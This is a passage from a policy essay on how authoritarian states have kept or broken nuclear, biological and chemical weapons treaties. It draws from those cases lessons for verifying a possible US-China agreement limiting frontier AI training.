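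Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues more fully for permanence in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He lists the use of powerful AI to seize or hold power as a major danger, alongside bioterrorism and loss of control. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, but autonomous weapons would not refuse. AI could also read and make sense of everyone's communications. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, though he thinks democracies and AI companies might also abuse such power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions, but that doesn't weaken his point about soldiers.

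Anastasopoulos and Lian showed how many false alarms a ruler gets when he tries to predict who will rebel. Their result doesn't undermine this concern either, because a ruler whose machines can put down any revolt has much less need to predict one.

The usual argument for leaving AI-enabled tyranny out of an agreement is that a treaty against one catastrophe need not solve another. The 1963 test ban kept most nuclear fallout out of the air but did nothing for Soviet dissidents, and few people now regret it for that reason. An engineered pandemic would also kill people who live under surveillance. If negotiators insisted on listing AI-enabled tyranny as a shared danger, they would be asking the Chinese government to sign a document that many readers would see as describing its own rule.

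This answer works as long as the agreement doesn't increase the risk of tyranny, but a monitored limit on training might. Governments would have to track chips and supervise developers, and if only a few approved laboratories could train the strongest models, the governments controlling those laboratories would gain power over everyone else. Suppose the United States valued that harm at 2 whether or not China complied. In the earlier example, its benefit from mutual restraint would fall from 9 to 7 and its loss if China cheated would rise from 11 to 13. To justify signing, it would then have to put the chance of Chinese compliance at 0.65 or more, instead of 0.55. Fear of tyranny can therefore be a good reason to refuse an agreement even when it gives no reason to think the other side will cheat.

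Negotiators could reduce the harm by applying the limit to the governments' own laboratories, including those run by the military and security services. They could also state in the agreement that it neither requires nor endorses control of political content. Beijing might accept such a statement, since it would also keep foreign inspectors from discussing Chinese censorship.

A narrow agreement with Beijing on weapons and loss of control would not address the abuses that concern ASPI, but most of the remedies ASPI proposes don't need China's consent. Democracies can keep such an agreement while refusing to buy politically filtered models, making companies disclose hidden moderation and restricting exports of surveillance technology. The Chinese government would probably object most to the export restrictions, and could point out that Framework 3.0 already counts such measures as a risk to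 AI safety.

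## How authoritarian states have kept nuclear and biological agreements

An agreement limited to weapons and loss of control would be worth little if Beijing signed it and then cheated. There is no treaty on frontier AI with a record to study, but repressive governments have been signing nuclear and biological agreements for more than half a century. For each case, it helps to know how repressive the state was, what it stood to gain by cheating, how well other countries could monitor it, and what it did. The Soviet Union is the most instructive case because it signed several agreements, some much easier for outsiders to check than others.

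### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A British draft had provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took that part out. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, when it took effect. The Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

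The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, and it expanded the programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Leading Soviet scientists had told the Communist Party's leaders that genetic engineering could produce germs able to defeat antibiotics and vaccines. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later defected. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, which he says together formed the largest biological warfare establishment in the world. Researchers have since rejected some of his claims, including one about a germ warhead for the SS-18 missile, but Soviet documents confirm that the programme was very large.

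Biopreparat hid its purpose from most of its own staff. Each institute told its neighbours that it did civilian research and its employees that it was working on defences against germ warfare. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. The KGB kept the records. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but didn't print the articles that say what it bans, which made it hard for employees to recognise and report a breach.

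In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, weren't convinced. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian had been living in the city and had noticed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Other scientists pointed out that the spores could have come from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, so even dozens of deaths downwind of the laboratory didn't prove a breach.

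Much stronger evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately in May 1990. That month, Mikhail Gorbachev received an internal memorandum describing the programme, and he afterwards told Western leaders that his country had no biological weapons.

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, ordered an end to the programme, and in May he acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In September his government conceded the violation in a joint statement with the United States and Britain that also promised access to military sites. Western experts visited civilian institutes until 1994. The Russian military then demanded visits to American laboratories overseas and argued over definitions until the arrangement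 collapsed, and it never opened its own main laboratories. Yeltsin either couldn't make his generals cooperate or made little effort to.

The U.S. State Department (2025), in its yearly report on other countries' compliance, still accuses Russia of running an offensive biological programme. It adds that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia denies having an offensive programme, and the public report gives little evidence that an outsider could test.

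The American government also made matters worse. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but until mid-1971 American agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the work was continuing in secret. No known Politburo document mentions these reports, so they may have had no effect, but they could have undermined a treaty that depended on trust. In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft protocol that would have given the convention inspectors. It argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

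### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar further inland could help guide interceptors. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that faced across its own territory.

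The Heritage Foundation, which campaigned against arms control with Moscow, reported in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that an American satellite photographed the station on a routine sweep. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said the station was as big as the Egyptian pyramids. Work had been going on for several years before the satellite photographed it, so even a huge building can escape notice if nobody is looking at that area.

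The Soviet Union had mundane reasons for building the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A CIA report of June 1986, cited in Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), correctly concluded that the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Soviet diplomats told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official whose arms control files Hoffman also quotes, wrote in a note of December 1986 (translated by the National Security Archive) that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

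The public admission took almost three more years. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress to the site, where they took more than a thousand photographs. Two months later five senior officials, including Shevardnadze, proposed acting on the radar only in exchange for American concessions. Their memorandum, which the National Security Archive published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, also complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. In 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported, and said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth.

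The Krasnoyarsk radar is evidence that detection alone does not deter cheating. The chance of being caught, p, was close to 1 because the building was so large, and the gain, g, was little more than a cheaper site. But L, the loss after being caught, was also small for years. The United States stayed in the treaty and signed a new one on missiles in 1987 while the radar was still standing. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use the episode to argue, correctly, that cheating need not prevent later agreements, but a government that knows this has less to fear from cheating.

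In 1988, American negotiators declared further nuclear agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow agreed to dismantle it the following year, and the two countries signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in 1991. Gorbachev had many other reasons for wanting better relations by then, so the threat may not fully explain Moscow's decision.

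### Missiles cut in half

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Crews blew up the unarmed missiles, cut them in half or burned their rocket stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

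Each side first listed its missiles and sites, and inspectors from the other side checked the lists within about three months. Each could then make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors also watched the destruction and the closing of bases. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections at former Soviet sites, and Soviet and then Russian teams had carried out 554 at American ones. (Both totals count the continuous monitoring of factories.)

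American inspectors lived beside one factory at Votkinsk in the Urals. It had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked very similar from the outside. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans insisted on watching the gate so that nobody could build a hidden force of SS-20s there.

Soviet compliance was good but not perfect. Before signing, Moscow had quietly given SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to three of its Warsaw Pact allies. The Americans learned of this only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it had some. American officials accused Moscow of bad faith, although the treaty bound only the two superpowers.

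The inspections were due to end in 2001, and Russia later broke the treaty. American officials later said that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to be illegal.

The end of inspections may not fully explain why Russia cheated. Russia cheated after the inspectors had left, but they had gone mainly to declared sites and might never have seen a new missile tested elsewhere. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, suggests that Russia may also have come to think the balance of forces had shifted against it since 1987. China, which never joined the treaty, had built many of the missiles it banned. Russia therefore had more to gain from cheating at a time when it was also less likely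 to be caught.

### New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side updated its figures every six months and could make 18 inspections a year, according to a guide from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2020 the Trump administration, which was skeptical of arms control, found that Russia was complying with the treaty, according to the Center's analysis of that year's compliance summary.

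Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in the war. Russia then stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry from missile test flights, according to a report by the U.S. State Department (2025). It said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

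In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead, and on 11 February Russian officials repeated the conditional promise (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). In Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and made no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

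The United States never found that Russia had exceeded the numerical limits. After 2023, though, nobody outside Russia could be sure it was within them, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside. Inspections had stopped because of a war unrelated to warhead limits. A crisis over Taiwan could stop inspections under an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way, even if both sides had complied until then.

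### South Africa, Libya, North Korea and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. The NPT allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used its records to check that no bomb material was missing. De Klerk was also ending apartheid and expected to hand over power, so his case is a poor guide to how rulers who intend to keep power would act.

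South Africa joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but later broke it. In the 1980s, a secret military programme called Project Coast cultivated germs and prepared poisons, partly to murder opponents of apartheid. The programme was much smaller than the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, but domestic control was one reason South Africa broke the treaty, because the government could use the banned weapons against its own people.

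Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought equipment for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors visiting Libya's declared sites didn't find it. In 2003, after secret talks with the Americans and British and the seizure of a shipload of parts, Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme and let foreigners fly the equipment out. His government remained among the most repressive in the world, so a state can disarm under inspection without becoming less repressive. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him in 2011, which has probably made other dictators warier of disarming.

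North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze the reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors lived nearby, and the freeze held until 2002. Meanwhile the government secretly worked on a second route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which can be done in an ordinary-looking building. The U.S. State Department concludes that North Korea was already violating the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. It has since tested six bombs and shown off two enrichment plants. Its leaders had about as much to gain from cheating as a government can, because they believed that a bomb would keep them in power.

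Iran had also hidden nuclear work from inspectors before it accepted tight limits on enrichment in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying, and Perkovich agrees that it still was when Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. By October 2024 it had about 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in bombs, according to the U.S. State Department. It had also never explained uranium traces at two undeclared sites that apparently dated from about 2003. So one of the world's harshest governments kept a closely inspected agreement for as long as the benefits lasted, while still refusing to explain its past nuclear work.

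### China's record

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. Perkovich observes that only the United States and Russia have negotiated such limits. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join them. There is therefore no record of how China behaves under the kind of agreement that most resembles a cap on AI training.

Because China is a recognised nuclear power, its main obligation under the NPT that others can observe is not to help more countries get the bomb. China had given Pakistan a great deal of help before joining the treaty in 1992. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment machines. After American protests, Beijing promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors.

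China has kept its promises on missile exports less reliably. In the early 1990s it agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary, unverified arrangement among exporters. Sales to Pakistan continued, the United States imposed sanctions, and in 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The United States has since accused Chinese companies of supplying missile programmes in Iran and elsewhere. Some of those companies may have acted without permission, but the Chinese government could probably have stopped the repeat offenders if it had wanted to.

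China's record on nuclear testing looks better. It stopped testing in 1996 and signed the treaty banning all tests (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). It hasn't ratified the treaty, but neither has the United States. China had carried out only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so it had more to learn from further tests and gave up more by stopping.

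According to the Arms Control Association, American officials now allege that China conducted a prohibited test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response. The seismic network that monitors the ban would almost certainly have detected a normal weapons test, but it can miss an explosion equal to a few tons of TNT. The dispute concerns explosions small enough that a cheating state would expect them to go undetected. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* suggests adding monitoring stations on or near the old Chinese, Russian and American test sites.

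The most serious charge is that China broke the ban on biological weapons. The U.S. State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after it joined the treaty in 1984. The department says it can't tell whether China destroyed what it had. China denies ever having had such a programme and has never mentioned one in the reports it has filed under the treaty every year since 1989. The treaty has no inspectors, so neither government can prove its case.

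### The cases side by side

The entries on repression and gain in this table are rough judgements, and other people would fill in some of the cells differently.

| State and agreement | Repression at home | Gain from cheating | How well others could watch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological weapons ban | Severe, easing after 1985 | Possibly large, if others had disarmed | Very poorly | Huge secret programme |
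| Soviet Union, ABM Treaty | Severe, easing after 1985 | Small | Well, by satellite | Built a banned radar, later dismantled it |
| Soviet Union, INF Treaty, 1987–1991 | Easing | Moderate | Very well | Destroyed 1,846 missiles |
| Russia, INF Treaty, after 2001 | Increasing | Larger than in 1987 | By satellites and spies only | Deployed a banned missile |
| Russia, New START, 2011–2022 | Increasing | Moderate | Very well until 2020 | Kept the limits |
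| Russia, New START, 2023–2026 | Severe | Moderate | By satellites and spies only | Stopped inspections and data; no finding that it exceeded the limits |
| South Africa, NPT | Easing | Small by 1991 | Well | Disarmed and stayed disarmed |
| Libya, NPT | Severe | Large | Poorly outside declared sites | Cheated, then gave up the equipment |
| North Korea, 1994 freeze and NPT | Extreme | Very large | Well at Yongbyon, poorly elsewhere | Froze Yongbyon, cheated elsewhere, left the treaty |
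| Iran, 2015 agreement | Severe | Large | Very well at declared sites | Complied until after the United States left |
| China, halt to nuclear tests | Severe | Moderate | Well, except for very small tests | No proven breach; United States alleges one |
| China, missile export promises | Severe | Money and influence | Patchily | Repeated American accusations |

In the table, how repressive a state was is a poor guide to whether it complied. Severely repressive states have both complied well and committed enormous breaches. How well outsiders could monitor compliance is a better guide, especially where one government behaved differently in two places, as North Korea did. But a dozen well-known cases aren't a random sample, and an undetected breach would appear here as compliance.

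### Whether inspectors made the difference

The Soviet government cheated on a massive scale on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and mostly complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which there were hundreds of inspections. A sceptic could argue that the weapons' military value, rather than the inspections, explains the difference. The SS-25 could hit most of the targets that the banned SS-20 had covered, so Moscow lost less military capability by giving up the SS-20 than the number of destroyed missiles suggests, whereas a secret germ arsenal would have given it a weapon its rivals lacked. Yet historians of the germ programme have never established whom the Soviet military meant to use the weapons against, or in what kind of war. Part of the programme's appeal seems to have been to scientists who wanted money for genetics.

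Gorbachev's record on biological weapons counts against another explanation, that his government was more honest because it was liberalising when the inspectors came. In the same years that he let Americans watch Soviet missiles burn, he allowed germ weapons research to continue and denied that it existed. The prospect of inspection appears to have influenced him. By November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy the germ stockpiles and the machines for filling bombs, because it expected foreign visitors under a future chemical weapons treaty. The research, which was much easier to pass off as medicine, went on.

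The same contrast appears under leaders who weren't liberalising. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet navy withdrew old missile submarines as new ones entered service, to stay within limits that American satellites could check, while Soviet scientists were building up Biopreparat. Putin's Russia passed the American review of New START compliance in 2020, although it had already deployed the missile that broke the INF Treaty. In both comparisons, the restricted weapons also differed in military value. New START allowed about as many warheads as Russia wanted to pay for, whereas the INF Treaty banned a missile it wanted.

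Inspections don't always prevent violations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia "routinely violated" the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, despite its many inspectors. Like the satellite over Krasnoyarsk, the inspectors could reveal a breach but couldn't make anyone respond to it.

The comparison with the United States best supports the linkage thesis. It signed the same biological treaty as the Soviet Union, with the same lack of inspectors, yet no evidence has emerged of an American programme like the Soviet Biopreparat. Treaty monitoring can't explain that difference. The United States may have been less tempted to cheat if its generals thought biological weapons useless beside nuclear ones. But an American programme of that size would also have had to stay hidden from Congress, newspapers and thousands of employees who were free to resign and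 talk. Perkovich argues more generally that states without rival parties, independent organisations or free media may find cheating less risky. Domestic control therefore probably matters most where a treaty provides no other way to detect cheating.

### Which treaties end up in the record

States choose which agreements to sign, and this distorts any record of how well they comply. Suppose that other countries offer a government 100 agreements. It would keep 38 of the 40 that require little, but only 15 of the 60 that are demanding. If it signs only the 40 easy ones, its record shows 95 per cent compliance, although it would have kept only 53 per cent of the whole set and a quarter of the demanding ones. A negotiator who relied on the 95 per cent figure when proposing a limit on AI training, surely a demanding agreement, would greatly overestimate the chance of compliance.

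Treaties with inspectors might have better compliance records than treaties without them even if inspectors never deterred anyone, because a government that plans to cheat has reason to avoid inspection. It has little reason to avoid a treaty without inspectors, since signing brings prestige and may persuade its rivals to disarm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes advantage over a rival as one of the ordinary motives for arms control agreements, alongside disarmament and stability, and notes that Germany and Japan pursued advantage between the world wars partly by cheating on naval limits.

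The INF Treaty is a partial answer to this. The United States proposed banning intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Perkovich recounts that officials such as Richard Perle backed the proposal partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. Few people in Washington expected Moscow to accept, but six years later it did, and it gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. This would have been a hard promise for Moscow to make in 1981. By 1987, however, Gorbachev had decided that the missiles were doing him more harm than good, so it may have been an easy promise for him.

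Inspections may deter states from cheating on an AI agreement, or they may discourage states that plan to cheat from signing it. The difference matters only a little to someone designing the agreement, because either effect makes the states that sign more trustworthy partners. But if the designer relies on inspections to keep cheats from signing, there may be no agreement at all.

### What AI shares with missiles and with germs

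The largest training runs could be verified in much the same way as missiles, because satellites can find the sites and inspectors can count the chips. A limit on such runs could copy the INF Treaty quite closely, with an initial declaration, visits at short notice and permanent monitors at a few important sites. The monitoring of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk is an encouraging precedent, because inspectors there could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked much like it.

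AI research inside a laboratory is more like biology than nuclear weapons work, because the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden research. A biologist may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, and an AI researcher may train a model to deceive people in order to test a safeguard, so a leaked document or an accident might prove no more than the deaths in Sverdlovsk did. Germs and models are also easier to restore than a missile that has been cut in half, since one vial is enough to grow a new stock of anthrax and one file is enough to run a model again.

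Waiting for a defector would take too long. The biological weapons ban had been in force for about 14 and a half years when Pasechnik defected from the Soviet Union. If that was a typical wait, the chance of a similar disclosure is about 7 per cent a year, or roughly 20 per cent over a three-year pause in AI development. This is a very crude estimate from one case, but it falls short of the 30 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

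AI will probably come to resemble missiles less, and germ weapons more, as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, since germ weapons never needed much space. Private companies also expect to earn enormous sums from AI, which was less true of either kind of weapon. They would object to inspectors for the same reason drug companies did in 2001, and they would have more money to press the objection.

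The United States and China have made promises about reporting AI incidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions. These promises mostly resemble biological agreements rather than nuclear ones, because only a few insiders would know of a breach.

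## Chemical weapons law and the exemption for domestic policing

Unlike nuclear missiles, some toxic chemicals are useful to police, and most forces use tear gas. The diplomats who negotiated a ban on chemical weapons therefore had to decide how to treat a technology that governments also use to control their own people. They banned toxic chemicals as weapons but let police keep some of them, which comes close to writing the separability thesis into law.

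The resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has 193 members, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### What the police may keep

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government promises "never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use only in war, but the convention also protects a government's own citizens.

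Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts domestic policing through its definition of a chemical weapon. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any such chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine to treat water, even though chlorine in a bomb would be a chemical weapon. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine and "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

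The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for riot control agents such as tear gas, which quickly irritate or disable people and wear off soon after exposure ends. Governments must declare which ones they hold, and Article I forbids them to use any as a "method of warfare". Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) recounts how American police and National Guard units tear-gassed protesters near the White House in 2020, which the convention did not prohibit because it was not warfare. Police, like armies, may not use sarin or the other chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list.

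In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson said that hardly anyone objected to letting police use tear gas at home. The dispute was over its use in war. Since 1984 the United States had wanted the chemical weapons treaty to exempt less lethal chemicals of the kind police use, in wording so broad that armies could have used them too. Meselson warned that soldiers would use the gas to make their guns more effective, as they had since the First World War.

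*New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 1994), an editorial, describes the hasty compromise behind the exemption. Some governments wanted room for new disabling chemicals, while others wanted to permit only "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". One, presumably the United States, needed to protect execution by lethal injection. Facing an August 1992 deadline, the negotiators settled on wording in which "domestic" no longer applies to law enforcement, and they never defined law enforcement.

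The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves gaps in what governments must declare. A government has to name its tear gases but not say how much it holds, so its declaration would look the same for a hundred canisters as for a hundred tonnes. It doesn't even have to name other chemicals it holds for law enforcement.

Lawyers have read the exemption in very different ways, according to *Incapacitating chemical agents* (2013), a Red Cross (ICRC) report on an expert meeting. Adolf von Wagner, a German diplomat who had helped negotiate the treaty, thought the exemption covered only tear gas and executions. The American law professor David Fidler thought it covered any chemical not on Schedule 1, although he thought a chemical was harder to justify when its users had less control over its effects.

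### The Moscow theatre

On 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and placed 18 suicide bombers among them. Early on the third morning, Russian security forces pumped gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. They shot most of the bombers while they lay unconscious. More than 730 hostages survived, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). The gas killed roughly one hostage in seven, or 125 people according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

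The security service had based the dose on an average person's reaction. Some hostages stayed awake and walked out while others stopped breathing, which suggests that no single dose could have been both effective and safe for everyone in the hall.

Secrecy probably added to the deaths. The security service apparently didn't tell the doctors about the gas until the evacuation was almost over, perhaps because it feared a leak. Hospitals had brought in surgeons to treat blast wounds, but they needed toxicologists. The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas was released. The court ruled that using the gas was not disproportionate but that the badly planned rescue had violated the right to life. It did not rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

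Russian officials argued that the gas wasn't lethal and so wasn't banned, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. But the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes those that only incapacitate, so that argument fails. The better defence was that a hostage rescue is law enforcement. Russia had evidently developed an opioid weapon without declaring it, though if Fidler's reading was right, it had no duty to declare it. The Russian government called the gas's composition a state secret. A decade later, a British defence laboratory identified two relatives of fentanyl in samples.

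No government seems to have challenged Russia formally at the OPCW. Fidler took this silence as a sign that the other members accepted what Russia had done. Others at the Red Cross meeting replied that one incident can't settle what a treaty means. Williams reported for SciDev.Net that a 2013 review conference dropped a passage on incapacitating chemicals from its final document.

In December 2021, Australia, Switzerland and the United States finally brought the matter to a vote. The members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that spraying such chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". China and Russia voted against it. The decision easily won the required two-thirds of votes cast, but fewer than half of the treaty's members voted for it.

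The decision's force is uncertain. South Korea's delegate said that it created no obligations, according to Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that it didn't name the chemicals it meant, which he numbered at about 10,000, and predicted that it would have no practical consequences. According to the American government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the vote was partly motivated by concern that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive use. If they were, the policing exemption had given them a respectable explanation for the research.

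The members took 19 years to close one gap, but their method was sensible. They ruled out a class of chemicals based on how the chemicals work and how police would deliver them, and stopped arguing about what counts as law enforcement.

### Syria

Bashar al-Assad's government built its chemical arsenal mainly to deter Israel, by most accounts, but used it on Syrians. Its crackdown on demonstrators in 2011 grew into a civil war. In August 2013, government forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to avoid American airstrikes.

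Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. By April 2026, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all the chemicals that left the country in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But from 2014 onwards, OPCW experts reported gaps in the declaration, and they had resolved only 7 of 26 open issues.

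Meanwhile, the attacks continued. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita in 2016, sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in 2017, and chlorine on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The Douma attack killed 43 people whom the investigators identified, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons.

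The penalties were late or limited. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and attacked again with Britain and France a year later. In April 2021 the treaty's members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to Oman Observer. It was the first such suspension, but a ruler fighting for his life could easily bear it. In the compliance condition, g was Assad's survival in power, and L was two rounds of missile strikes and the loss of voting rights.

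Assad fell in December 2024. His successors opened suspected sites to inspectors, who in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In July the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights.

Controlling the population was clearly one of Assad's motives for the breach, though by then he was also fighting a war against armed rebels. The policing exemption played no part in the breach, since Assad never claimed that dropping chlorine from a helicopter was law enforcement.

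### Novichok

In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's house in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, survived, as did his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation.

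In August 2020 another Novichok nearly killed Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician. Forty-five governments formally questioned Russia under the convention and found its answers unsatisfactory. Russia, which denies both poisonings, said the same of the answers to its own questions.

More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights but never Russia's.

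If the Russian state poisoned Navalny, domestic control was almost certainly the reason. Skripal lived abroad and had no following in Russia, but his poisoning would have warned other Russian officers against working with foreigners. Such warnings matter for verification because the best evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from a defector.

Inspectors who measure stockpiles in tonnes had little chance of preventing either attack, because a perfume bottle can hold enough nerve agent to kill many people. A government can destroy its entire declared arsenal and still keep that much.

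### Project Coast

South Africa's military set up Project Coast in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and hid its laboratories behind private companies. The project's official purpose was defence against gas, which commanders feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola might use. They also wanted new ways to subdue crowds in the black townships. The laboratories made large amounts of the drugs ecstasy and methaqualone, supposedly to calm rioters.

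The project also supplied poison to murderers. In 1989 the church leader Frank Chikane nearly died after someone put a pesticide-like poison in his clothes. Scientists later told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about poisoned chocolates, anthrax in cigarettes and research into secretly making black women infertile. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

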